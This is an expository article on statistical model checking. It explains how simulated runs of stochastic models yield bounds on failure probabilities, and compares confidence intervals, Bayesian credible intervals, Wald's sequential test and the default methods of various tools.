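# Statistical Model Checking: Confidence Bounds from Simulating Stochastic Models

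## Stochastic models, simulated runs and confidence statements

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system that behaves partly at random breaks a stated requirement. An analyst writes an executable model of the system, simulates it many times, counts the simulations in which the requirement fails, and uses the count to calculate a bound on the probability of failure. The bound has a stated chance of being wrong. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists applications in hardware, biology and cybersecurity and names eleven software tools that implement the method.

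Ordinary model checking software goes through every state that a model can reach and computes the answer from all of them. Statistical model checking simulates only a random sample of the model's possible histories.

### A small Markov chain, and programs as larger ones

The simplest stochastic model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a set of states, a starting state, and a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The probabilities in a row add up to one, and they depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. Here is a chain for a robot that is in the clear, near an obstacle, or in a collision:

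| From | to clear | to near | to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Near | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A run, also called a "trace" or "path", is one sequence of states that the chain can pass through. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) defines its probability as the product of the probabilities of its steps. The run in which a robot starts in the clear, comes near an obstacle and then collides has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The run in which it first spends one more step in the clear has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0009. No other run leads to a collision within three steps, so the probability of a collision within three steps is 0.0019.

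For a realistic system, people rarely write such a table by hand. Instead, they write a program that stores the robot's position, speed and sensor readings in variables and updates them at each step using random numbers. This probabilistic program is a compact description of a Markov chain. Each possible combination of variable values and current place in the code is a state, and the random draws determine the transition probabilities. Executing the program once from the start produces one run, with exactly the probability that the chain assigns to that run.

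A one-page program can describe an enormous chain, since ten variables with a hundred possible values each have 10^20 joint values. The simulator in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, therefore draws its runs directly from the model's source text and never builds the chain, according to PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking*. Darbon, Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2006), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking for Programs*, did the same for C programs. For requirements of the plain kind discussed here, Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, ask only that the system can be executed and that its runs have well-defined probabilities, so it need not be a Markov chain in the strict sense.

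That last condition excludes programs that leave a choice open, such as whether an operator presses a button, without giving it a probability. Such a program has no single failure probability. PRISM still simulates it by making the choice uniformly at random, and prints a warning.

### A controller that fails once in a million runs

*Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes a model in which a robot crosses a square floor from one corner to the opposite one while a janitor wanders at random. The robot stands still whenever the janitor occupies the next square. Suppose instead that the robot's sensor sometimes misses the janitor and the controller drives on. In this version, a run lasts 1,000 steps and fails if the robot hits the janitor, and the failure probability p is one in a million per run.

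We know p here only because we assumed its value. An analyst with the simulator has only the runs, and a batch of 1,000 runs will contain no failure 99.9% of the time.

### How one run settles a property

To count failures, a computer must decide for each run whether the requirement held. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, makes the requirement precise enough for this. Its basic building block is the time-bounded "until", which means that condition A holds until condition B becomes true, and B becomes true within t steps. "A collision occurs within 1,000 steps" is the special case in which A is always true and B is the collision. The requirement on the robot, "no collision within 1,000 steps", is the negation of that statement. Statements like these, which are true or false of a run, are called properties.

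The time limit guarantees that every run eventually shows whether the property holds. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, the 2002 paper that started the field, Younes and Simmons extend a run only until B becomes true, A becomes false or the limit passes. If the robot hits the janitor at step 37, the simulator can stop there, but a run without a collision has to go the full 1,000 steps. Without a time limit, some runs may never show whether the property holds, and by default PRISM stops them at 10,000 steps and reports an error.

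Each run thus yields a single yes or no. Since every run starts over with new random numbers, n runs behave like n independent tosses of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. The robot, the floor and the janitor affect the statistics only through p.

### Computing p from all states, or sampling it

Exhaustive probabilistic model checking calculates p by covering every state. For the small chain above, the calculation works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the probability of a collision is 0.01 from "near" and 0 from "clear". With two steps left, it is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 from "clear" and still 0.01 from "near". With three steps left, it is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019 from "clear", which agrees with the sum over runs. Each round uses the previous round's value for every state, so the software must hold at least one number per state in memory.

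Exhaustive computation usually fails because it runs out of memory. Younes and colleagues, working with continuous-time chains, had to store three numbers per state within a limit of 700 megabytes, which allowed at most 31 million states and about 27 million in practice. Their sampling tool had to store little more than the current state. Exhaustive computation takes time proportional to the time limit multiplied by the number of possible transitions, while sampling takes time proportional, at worst, to the time limit multiplied by the number of runs. The number of runs needed depends on p and the tolerated error, not on the number of states.

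Hérault and colleagues compared exhaustive checking with sampling on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which n philosophers share n forks and each needs two forks to eat. They checked a randomised protocol for the property that if someone is hungry, someone eventually eats. The table gives running times in seconds on the same workstation for PRISM's exhaustive method and for APMC, their own sampling tool.

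| Philosophers | States | PRISM, exhaustive | APMC, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64,858 | 0.87 | 56 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10^19 | 137 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10^24 | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not built | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not built | out of memory | 8,364 |

PRISM handled models with up to 10^24 states because it stores regular structure in compressed form, and it was the faster tool for up to 20 philosophers. Sampling time also grew, although the number of runs was the same in every row. The runs became longer, from 23 steps with five philosophers to 148 with a hundred, and each step involved more philosophers. Sampling therefore still takes longer on larger models, but its time does not grow in proportion to the number of states.

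Simulation is less accurate than exhaustive computation. APMC's estimates in this experiment were good to within 0.01, which is enough for a protocol that should almost always succeed. The same error makes them useless for the robot, because it is ten thousand times the probability being estimated. Younes and colleagues point out that exhaustive computation can be made more accurate with almost no extra work. It is therefore the better method for a failure probability of one in a million whenever the model is small enough. However, Budde and colleagues recall that the common stopping rule of value iteration, a standard exhaustive algorithm, can lead to arbitrarily wrong results, and that researchers have since had to repair it in many settings.

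### Where the method came from

In 2002, Younes and Simmons combined simulation and statistical testing with temporal logic, so that one procedure could check any time-bounded property of any system that can generate runs. People had already been estimating probabilities by simulation for decades, and the statistical test came from Abraham Wald, who published it in 1945. Younes and Simmons were interested in systems with complicated timing, for which no exhaustive method existed, and they tested whether the probability of a property lies above or below a given threshold.

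Hérault and colleagues came to the subject from randomised approximation algorithms, a line of work that Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008) trace to 2001. Hérault's group wanted to estimate the probability itself, and saw knowing the number of runs in advance as an advantage over Younes and Simmons's approach. The field's present name appears in the title of another 2004 paper, *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, which describes the statistical approach as less accurate than the numerical one and its guarantees of correctness as only probabilistic.

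How much of this was new computer science is debatable. Legay and Delahaye observe that well-known statistical methods are enough for time-bounded properties, and they wonder whether the computer scientist's contribution is practical rather than theoretical.

### What "p is below u with 95% confidence" means

Suppose that 1,000 runs of the robot produce no failure. A standard procedure then gives 0.003 as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. If p were 0.003, the probability of 1,000 runs without a failure would be 0.997^1000, or just under 5%, and if p were larger, the probability would be lower still.

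The 95% is a property of the procedure. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, with 1,000 fresh runs each time, the share of repetitions in which the reported bound was correct for the true p would be the procedure's coverage. A 95% procedure must have coverage of at least 95% for every value that p might have, because nobody knows p beforehand. Budde and colleagues call such a procedure sound, and they show that many existing tools rely on formulas that are not. The remaining 5% is the error probability, usually written δ. It reflects chance in the sampling, not how dangerous the robot is.

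When p is one in a million, the bound in the example is correct in every repetition, because a batch with no failures gives 0.003 and any failure raises the bound. If p were 0.0031, about 4.5% of batches would have no failures, and their bound of 0.003 would be false. A batch with one failure would give a bound of about 0.0047, which would be correct.

The model fixes p, so p either is below 0.003 or is not. Assigning a probability to p being below 0.003 requires knowing how likely each value of p was before the simulation, and the procedure uses no such information. The report therefore does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.003.

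The distinction matters when someone selects among results. Suppose a company simulates 1,000 controller designs 1,000 times each, and every design has p = 0.0031. About 45 designs will show no failures, and for each of these the company will report, falsely, that p is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. The procedure has worked as specified, since more than 95% of the thousand bounds are correct, but it does not protect a customer who sees only the 45 best designs.

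Experts make this mistake too. Younes and Simmons first define their error limit correctly, as the probability that the test rejects a hypothesis given that the hypothesis is true. A page later, their formulas apply the same limit to the probability that the hypothesis is true given that the test has rejected it. Their test is unaffected, but its error limit does not bound this second probability.

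The report is also limited to the model, because p describes the simulated floor, with its simulated janitor and assumed rate of sensor errors. If real janitors walk into the path of robots more often than the simulated one does, the real collision rate may be far above the bound, and more runs would only make the estimate for the model more precise.

### Three questions about the same runs

An analyst who wants to know p gets an estimate and an interval whose width depends on the number of runs.

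An analyst may only need to know whether p is below some limit, say one in a hundred thousand. This often takes far fewer runs than estimating p, because a controller that fails in one run out of ten can be ruled out after a few dozen. Younes and colleagues consider it generally a waste of effort to carefully estimate a probability that turns out to be nowhere near the limit. PRISM has a separate method for thresholds, which decides after each run whether to continue. If p is very close to the limit, no reasonable number of runs will tell the two apart.

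Or he may care about damage. A count of failures treats a robot that brushes the janitor's sleeve the same as one that breaks his leg. To tell them apart, each run yields a numerical loss instead of a yes or no, and the quantity to bound is the average loss per run. This average is harder to bound than a failure probability. A yes-or-no outcome always lies between 0 and 1, but a loss may have no known upper limit, and an accident too rare to appear in the sample may be severe enough to dominate the average. Budde and colleagues note that no statistical method gives a sound interval for the mean of a distribution whose shape is unknown and whose values have no limit. The analyst first has to derive a limit from the structure of the model.

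## Estimating a probability from a fixed number of runs

An analyst fixes the number of runs n in advance and counts the k runs that fail. The natural estimate of the failure probability p is k/n. Statisticians have various ways to bound how often k/n differs from p by more than a given amount. Two well-known bounds hold for every p, but one needs nearly twice as many runs as the other. Several popular bounds hold only for some values of p.

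### Okamoto's bound

In 1959 the statistician Masashi Okamoto proved a bound, independent of p, on the error of the share of runs that fail. Let X be 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise, and let ε be the absolute error that the analyst will tolerate. The share exceeds p by at least ε exactly when the sum of X − p over all n runs is at least nε.

Take any positive number s. The sum is at least nε exactly when e^(s × sum) is at least e^(snε). A quantity that is never negative can reach a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, because otherwise its mean would be larger. The probability of overshooting is therefore at most e^(−snε) times the mean of e^(s × sum). Since the runs are independent, that mean is the n-th power of the mean for a single run, which statisticians call an exponential moment:

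M(s) = (1 − p) e^(−sp) + p e^(s(1 − p))

The next step removes p. The logarithm of M(s) is ln(1 − p + p e^s) − sp. At s = 0 its value and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = p e^s / (1 − p + p e^s). Since q lies between 0 and 1, q(1 − q) never exceeds 1/4, and so ln M(s) never exceeds s²/8. This gives

P(k/n − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε + ns²/8)

for every positive s. The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument, applied to the runs that did not fail, limits the probability of undershooting. The share therefore misses p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the error probability δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

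n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an absolute error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the number of runs is ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445. This number is the same whether a controller fails half the time or never fails.

Under this formula, raising the confidence adds far fewer runs than reducing the error. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the 18,445 runs to 38,005, while reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 increases them to about 1.84 million. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding extended the result from yes-or-no outcomes to any independent values between fixed limits, which is useful when runs produce losses. Papers and manuals therefore call the same formula the Okamoto, Hoeffding or Chernoff–Hoeffding bound.

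The derivation is loose in two places. It uses the limit of 1/4 on q(1 − q) in place of the variance of a single run, p(1 − p), which equals 1/4 only when p = 0.5 and is 0.09 when p = 0.1. The step from a probability to a mean is also loose, even at p = 0.5. With 18,445 runs and p = 0.5, the share differs from p by 0.01 or more in about 0.7% of batches, compared with the 5% the analyst allowed. With p = 0.1, this happens in fewer than one batch in 100,000.

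### Clopper and Pearson's interval

Clopper and Pearson (1934) avoided this waste by computing the binomial probabilities instead of bounding them. Given k failures in n runs, their method rejects a value of p as too high if it would make k or fewer failures less probable than δ/2, and as too low if it would make k or more failures less probable than δ/2. The remaining values form the interval.

The robot controller had no failures in 1,000 runs. A value of p is too high if (1 − p)^1000 is below 0.025, which happens when p is above 0.0037, and no value is too low, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.0037. (The upper bound in the previous section was 0.003 because the analyst wanted no lower limit and put the whole 5% on the upper side.) Okamoto's bound allows an error of 0.043 for 1,000 runs, so its interval runs from 0 to 0.043, more than ten times as wide.

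Whatever the true p is, the interval misses it with probability at most δ. The upper limit falls below p only if the batch shows so few failures that, under p, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is below δ/2. These counts are all the counts up to some cut-off, so their total probability is also below δ/2. By the same argument, the lower limit exceeds p with probability below δ/2. The interval is usually wrong less often than δ, because counts are whole numbers and the probability of a count at or below the cut-off is rarely close to δ/2. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that this makes the method's common name, the "exact" interval, slightly misleading.

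The interval is also never wider than Okamoto's. At its upper limit u, the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly δ/2. Okamoto's bound limits this probability to at most e^(−2n(u − k/n)²), so u is at most Okamoto's ε above k/n. The same argument applies to the lower limit.

Unlike Okamoto's interval, this one has a width that depends on how many runs fail, so the analyst cannot calculate the required number of runs directly from a formula. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs fail, so the analyst needs only the smallest n at which that widest interval is at most 2ε wide. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues give 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Okamoto's method. The normal approximation at p = 0.5 gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 runs, and the remaining 97 allow for the counts being whole numbers.

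If p is smaller, the same 9,701 runs give a narrower interval than the analyst asked for. With one run in ten failing, the interval extends only about 0.006 to either side. Near zero the interval is lopsided, and its midpoint then lies within ε of p, but the observed share of failing runs may be further away.

### Intervals that are right only on average

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, called the Wald or normal interval. It extends from k/n by z times the estimated standard error, √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n), in each direction, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that k/n becomes approximately normally distributed as n grows. The theorem does not give the n required, which depends on p.

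With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. For the robot that fails once in a million runs, the analyst would report with 95% confidence that p is exactly zero in nearly every batch of 1,000 runs, and the interval would contain the true p in only 0.1% of batches.

Unlike the normal interval, Wilson's interval of 1927 has a positive width even when no run fails. It contains every value of p that lies within z standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is computed from that value of p instead of from the share. At 95% confidence, Agresti and Coull's method adds two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes to the data and then applies the normal interval. Vasileva and Zuliani (2018), in *An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability*, describe both methods and note that the coverage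 of many such intervals can be poor when p is close to 0 or 1.

These methods have the stated coverage on average over all values of p between 0 and 1, weighted equally. This is weaker than soundness, because a method can have poor coverage for p below 0.01, the values that safety analysis mostly concerns, and make up for it with good coverage elsewhere. Values below 0.01 are only a hundredth of the range, so they have little effect on the average.

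### Computing coverage for 50 runs

Budde and colleagues describe how to calculate a method's coverage at a given p without simulation. With 50 runs, there are 51 possible counts, from 0 to 50. Each count has a binomial probability under p and an interval that the method would report. The coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p.

With p = 0.02, 50 runs and 90% confidence (z = 1.645), the normal interval misses p when no run fails, which has probability 0.364, or when five or more fail, which has probability 0.003. Its coverage is therefore 63%. The table gives the same calculation for four methods and three values of p.

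| Method | p = 0.0044 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 20% | 63% | 88% |
| Wilson | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Okamoto | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of several intervals for 50 runs over the whole range of p. Coverage fell below 90% at many values of p for the normal interval, Wilson's interval, and the interval based on Student's t-distribution, which uses a somewhat larger multiplier than z. Okamoto's coverage stayed above 98% for every p. Clopper–Pearson's stayed above 90%, with much narrower intervals than Okamoto's. They chose 50 runs because, when the number of runs is large, the calculation takes a lot of computation and rounding errors become a problem.

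Wilson's interval with a continuity correction is unsound, although it looked sound in this experiment. The correction widens the interval a little to allow for counts being whole numbers. Meggendorfer and two colleagues had stated in a theorem that the corrected interval has sufficient coverage for all p. All three later joined Budde and others in classing it as unsound, because its coverage falls short at confidence levels of about 95% and above when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, if 1 of 1,000 runs fails, the corrected 99% interval starts at 0.000033. If p is really 0.00003, every batch of 1,000 runs with any failure gives an interval entirely above p. About 3% of batches have a failure, so the interval misses p about 3% of the time, although the stated error probability is 1%.

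### What the software tools do by default

Budde and colleagues looked up the default method in each of eleven statistical model checkers, mostly in the papers that introduced the tools, and for some also in the current version or its documentation. They distinguished between letting the user fix the number of runs and letting the user fix the error, in which case the tool determines the number of runs, though not every tool supports both.

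| User fixes | Sound and efficient | Sound but wasteful | Unsound or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number of runs | COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC | C-SMC, PLASMA Lab, older MODES | FIG, PRISM, SBIP |
| the error | none | PLASMA Lab, SBIP | COSMOS, FIG, HYPEG, MultiVeSta, PRISM, SMC Storm, UPPAAL SMC, older MODES |

All five entries under "sound but wasteful" are there because they use Okamoto's bound. The unsound entries in the first row use the normal interval, Student's t, or Wilson's interval without the correction. Most tools in the second row recompute an interval after every run and stop once it looks narrow enough, which voids the guarantee even when the underlying interval is sound. MODES and SMC Storm used a method by Chen that has no known violations but has not been completely proved.

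UPPAAL SMC appears in both outer columns because it uses Clopper–Pearson, which is the right choice for a fixed number of runs, but applies it after every run when the user fixes only the error. UPPAAL's documentation page *Confidence Intervals* reports that, at an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, UPPAAL stops after at most 411 runs, and after as few as 72 when p is very small, while Okamoto's bound requires 738.

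An unsound method can still give good results on a particular model. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Nimal (2010) added several methods to PRISM and repeated each one 100 times on a model called "poll". For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the interval based on Student's t needed fewer than 9,200 runs per repetition, about half of what Okamoto's bound requires, and its observed error rate was close to the stated 5%. Clopper–Pearson, which is proven sound, would have needed at most a few hundred more runs. Those extra runs are worthwhile for a PRISM user who does not know in advance whether p is moderate or tiny.

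Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson in both situations. A user who fixes the error should first compute the number of runs needed in the worst case, in which half the runs fail, and then carry out exactly that many. For an error of 0.05 at 90% confidence, this takes 290 runs, compared with 600 using Okamoto's bound, which they advise against for estimating probabilities. Their tool, MODES, used the corrected Wilson interval by default in version 3.1.273 and had switched to Clopper–Pearson by version 3.1.281. Some methods, such as the Blyth–Still–Casella and Wang methods, produce even shorter sound intervals, but they are intricate to program and slow to compute.

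The recommended Clopper–Pearson interval dates from 1934. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that a recent "scenario-based" method from the verification literature produces a weaker version of it. Researchers kept using the looser Hoeffding–Okamoto bound in newer work on systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, still list it as the usual choice there and call it overly conservative.

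### Pilot runs and Massart's bound

Planning for the worst case wastes runs if p is far from one half. Bounds that use the variance, such as Bennett's inequality, would need fewer runs, but the variance depends on the unknown p. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that if the analyst has to insert the largest possible variance, 1/4, Bennett's inequality is always worse than Hoeffding's.

Pascal Massart's bound is never worse than Okamoto's, and it is better when p is known to be away from one half. It states that

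P(k/n − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−nε² / (2v)), with v = (p + ε/3)(1 − p − ε/3)

Replacing v with its maximum, 1/4, gives Okamoto's bound. When p is below one half, the bound on the probability of overestimating p also holds for underestimating it, so 2v ln(2/δ)/ε² runs are enough. If the analyst knew in advance that p was at most 0.1, an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence would require 6,836 runs instead of the 18,445 given by Okamoto's bound.

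A two-step method first uses a pilot sample to find an upper bound on p, which takes up part of the allowed error probability. Suppose the analyst allots an error probability of 1% to this step, and 80 of 1,000 pilot runs fail. The 99% Clopper–Pearson interval then lies below 0.11. With the remaining 4%, Massart's bound at p = 0.11 requires 7,863 new runs, for a total of 8,863.

The pilot interval is wrong with probability at most 1%. If it is right, the second step misses p by 0.01 or more with probability at most 4%. The final estimate therefore misses p by that much with probability at most 1% + 4% = 5%. The second estimate must use only the fresh runs, or this argument no longer holds.

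If p is close to one half, Massart's bound saves nothing, and with only 4% error probability left, the second step needs about 19,560 runs on top of the pilot's 1,000. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking*, developed schemes from Massart's bound and a rough initial confidence interval, and report smaller samples with guaranteed error bounds. Budde and colleagues accept the two-step approach as sound, and also describe a version that uses Clopper–Pearson in the second step. Since a single Clopper–Pearson calculation needs only 9,701 runs in the worst case, a pilot with Massart's bound reduces the number of runs only when p is fairly far from one half, as in the example, where it saved 838 runs.

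### The Bayesian version

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any runs. The results of the runs update the prior to a posterior distribution. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) applied this approach to models written in Simulink, an engineering tool for simulating control systems. Its main example was a fault-tolerant fuel controller.

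The posterior is easy to compute if the prior is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k failures in n runs, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. A prior that treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely has a = b = 1. With this prior, the posterior after 1,000 runs without a failure has parameters 1 and 1,001 and places 95% of its probability below 0.003. The range from 0 to 0.003 is called a 95% credible interval.

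That figure agrees with the earlier upper bound to three decimal places, but it means that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.003. The credible interval's 95% coverage is again an average over values of p, now weighted by the prior. For any single value of p, the interval may contain p much more or much less often than that.

The difference becomes large when the prior strongly favors small values of p. Suppose an engineer has seen similar controllers work well and chooses a = 1 and b = 9,999, the same distribution she would get by starting from the uniform prior and observing 9,998 runs without a failure. After 1,000 actual runs without a failure, her 95% credible bound is 0.00027, one eleventh of the earlier bound, mostly because of the runs implied by her prior. If p is in fact 0.001, her bound is too low whenever five or fewer of the 1,000 runs fail, which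 happens in more than 99.9% of batches.

The prior's influence is an advantage for someone with solid prior knowledge. In *A Bayesian approach to model checking biological systems*, Jha, Clarke and colleagues (2009) count the ability to use existing biological knowledge among their method's advantages. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) adds that the earlier Bayesian work also aimed to handle rare events better, since a small sample with no failures would otherwise suggest that p is zero. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a particular prior for Markov models in general, but they accept them where the prior is known.

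Zuliani et al. and Jha et al. both report that their methods verify models faster than the best existing statistical techniques, and Jha et al. claim this even without prior knowledge. Such comparisons need care because a method that only has to be right on average over the prior can often stop sooner than one that has to be right for every p.

Credible bounds can also hold at their stated rate among selected designs, which confidence bounds do not guarantee. In the earlier example, the customer sees only the controllers that had no failures in 1,000 runs. If the prior correctly describes how p varies among all the company's designs, 95% of the credible bounds on those controllers will be true on average, because the posterior already accounts for their having no failures. The company would have to know that distribution, though, and bounds based on a prior chosen for convenience may not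 achieve this rate.

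## Testing a threshold and stopping early

The standard way to check whether p is below some limit is the sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons took from Abraham Wald. After every run, the analyst calculates how strongly the results so far favour one answer over the other, and stops once the evidence is strong enough, often long before a fixed batch of runs would end. An analyst who wants an interval instead of a decision can also stop early, but needs intervals designed for repeated checking.

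### Two hypotheses with a gap between them

Suppose the robot's operator will accept the controller if p is below 0.0015. No test can be reliable at every value of p near that limit, because the chance that a test rejects the controller changes smoothly with p. A test that rejects 99% of the time at 0.001501 also rejects almost 99% of the time at 0.001499, where it should accept.

The analyst therefore chooses an indifference region, a band around the limit in which either answer will do. Here it runs from 0.001 to 0.002. If p is 0.001 or less, the test rejects with probability at most α. If p is 0.002 or more, it accepts with probability at most β. Both α and β are 1%.

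Wald's test compares only p = 0.001 and p = 0.002, the two ends of the region, but its error bounds also hold for all the values beyond them. Suppose the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each run and counts the run as a failure if the number is below p. With the same random numbers, a larger p can only turn successes into failures, and extra failures can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. The chance of rejection therefore rises with p, so a test that wrongly rejects 1% of the time at p = 0.001 does so no more often at p = 0.0005.

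### The running likelihood ratio

After m runs with d failures, the analyst computes

R = (0.002^d × 0.998^(m−d)) / (0.001^d × 0.999^(m−d))

The numerator is the probability of exactly these results if p is 0.002, and the denominator is their probability if p is 0.001. R starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, and each run without a failure reduces it by about 0.1%. The analyst rejects the controller as soon as R reaches A = (1 − β)/α, accepts it as soon as R falls to B = β/(1 − α), and otherwise simulates another run. With both error rates at 1%, A is 99 and B is 1/99.

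If no run fails, R falls to 1/99 after 4,589 runs and the analyst accepts. Each failure postpones acceptance by 693 runs. Seven failures within the first 263 runs are enough to reject.

Legay and Delahaye's overview gives the same ratio but mistakenly swaps the two decisions, so a programmer who followed it would accept the less likely hypothesis each time.

### Why the boundaries limit the errors

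Consider every sequence of results that ends in rejection. R is at least A at the end of each one, so each is at least A times as probable under p = 0.002 as under p = 0.001. Adding up all these sequences, the probability of rejecting when p is 0.001 is at most 1/A times the probability of rejecting when p is 0.002. The same argument for acceptance uses B. If α′ and β′ are the error rates that the test actually has, then

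α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A and β′ ≤ B(1 − α′)

With Wald's boundaries, α′ is therefore at most α/(1 − β), and β′ at most β/(1 − α). In the example both limits are 1/99, or 1.01%. The sum α′ + β′ is also at most α + β, so at most one error rate can exceed its target. An analyst who wants a limit of exactly 1% on each can use 100 and 1/100 as boundaries, which adds ten runs when there are no failures.

The real error rates are usually lower than the guaranteed bounds because the final run tends to take R past the boundary. In an example from Legay and Delahaye, the hypotheses are 0.5 and 0.3 and the target error rates are 20% and 10%. The inequalities guarantee rates of at most 22.2% and 12.5%, while 10,000 simulated tests gave 17.5% and 8.2%.

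### How many runs the test needs

The logarithm of R changes by ln 2 = 0.693 when a run fails and by −0.0010015 when it does not. By a result known as Wald's identity, the expected total change equals the expected number of runs N multiplied by the mean change per run. At the end the total is roughly ln A or ln B, so with p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.002,

E[N] ≈ (P(reject) × ln A + P(accept) × ln B) / (p ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)))

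If p is 0.001, the numerator is 0.01 × 4.595 − 0.99 × 4.595 = −4.503. The denominator is −0.000307, so the test needs about 14,700 runs on average. The table gives the result for other values of p.

| True p | Average number of runs | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 4,590 | accept |
| 0.001 | 14,700 | accept |
| 0.00144 | 30,400 | either |
| 0.002 | 11,600 | reject |
| 0.1 | 67 | reject |

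When the true probability is 0.00144, the mean change per run is zero and the formula does not apply. The average number of runs is then (ln 99)² divided by the mean squared change. The figures ignore overshoot, so those in the last three rows are slightly too low.

An analyst who fixes the number of runs in advance needs about 31,600 to reach the same error rates, and rejects if more than 45 fail. Wald's test needs less than half as many runs when p is at either end of the region, and a tiny fraction of that number when the controller is very bad.

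The number of runs rises steeply as the region narrows. A region from 0.00145 to 0.00155 is ten times narrower, and the test then needs about 1.36 million runs on average when p is 0.00145, which is 93 times as many.

### What the optimality theorem covers

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer runs on average, either when p equals p₀ or when p equals p₁. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives an elementary proof for a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. For this coin, Wald's test with symmetric boundaries reduces to tossing until heads or tails leads by a set number c. To distinguish a heads probability of 0.6 from one of 0.4 with an error rate of at most 1%, c must be 12, which gives an error rate of 0.76%. A lead of 11 would give 1.14%.

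Their proof represents any stopping rule as a grid with the number of heads along one axis and the number of tails along the other. Each cell is coloured for "toss again" or one of the two answers. A colouring's score is its total error rate plus a fixed penalty per expected toss. Starting from an arbitrary colouring, the proof changes a few cells at a time until only two parallel boundary lines remain. Apart from one arbitrarily small increase at the start, no change raises the score, so the parallel lines are the best rule for that penalty.

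The theorem covers only the average number of runs when p is exactly p₀ or p₁. It does not cover the values in between, where the test is slowest, or how long a single test can take. The test ends with probability 1, but there is no upper limit on its length. If p is 0.00144, roughly one test in 40 is still undecided after 100,000 runs, more than three times the size of the fixed batch.

Chen (2010), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits*, objects to Wald's test on both grounds and proposes an alternative with a maximum number of runs. The test stops when a lower confidence limit for p rises above the bottom of the indifference region or an upper limit falls below the top. It uses Clopper-Pearson limits, computed at a stricter level than the desired error rate because the analyst looks at them repeatedly. A numerical search finds a strict enough level, and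 it needs to check the error rate only at the two ends of the region. For 0.001 against 0.002, with limits at the 1% level, Chen's formula caps the test at about 67,000 runs, and the cap rises as the search tightens the level. An analyst with a fixed computing budget may prefer this test to Wald's, even though Wald's needs fewer runs on average when p is at either end of the region.

Sequential tests also need care on parallel machines. A run that fails early finishes early, so if the analyst counts results as they arrive, failures are over-represented at the start. Counting them in the order the runs were launched avoids this. Legay and Delahaye note that Vesta, one of the first two tools in the field, used fixed batches because they are easier to distribute over many processors, and that Younes showed that sequential tests are easy to distribute too.

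### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, apply to sets of runs rather than to single runs. In computer security, for example, "probabilistic noninterference" means that an observer learns nothing about a secret input from the public output, so the output 0 must be equally likely whether the secret is 0 or 1. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) extended Wald's test to hyperproperties.

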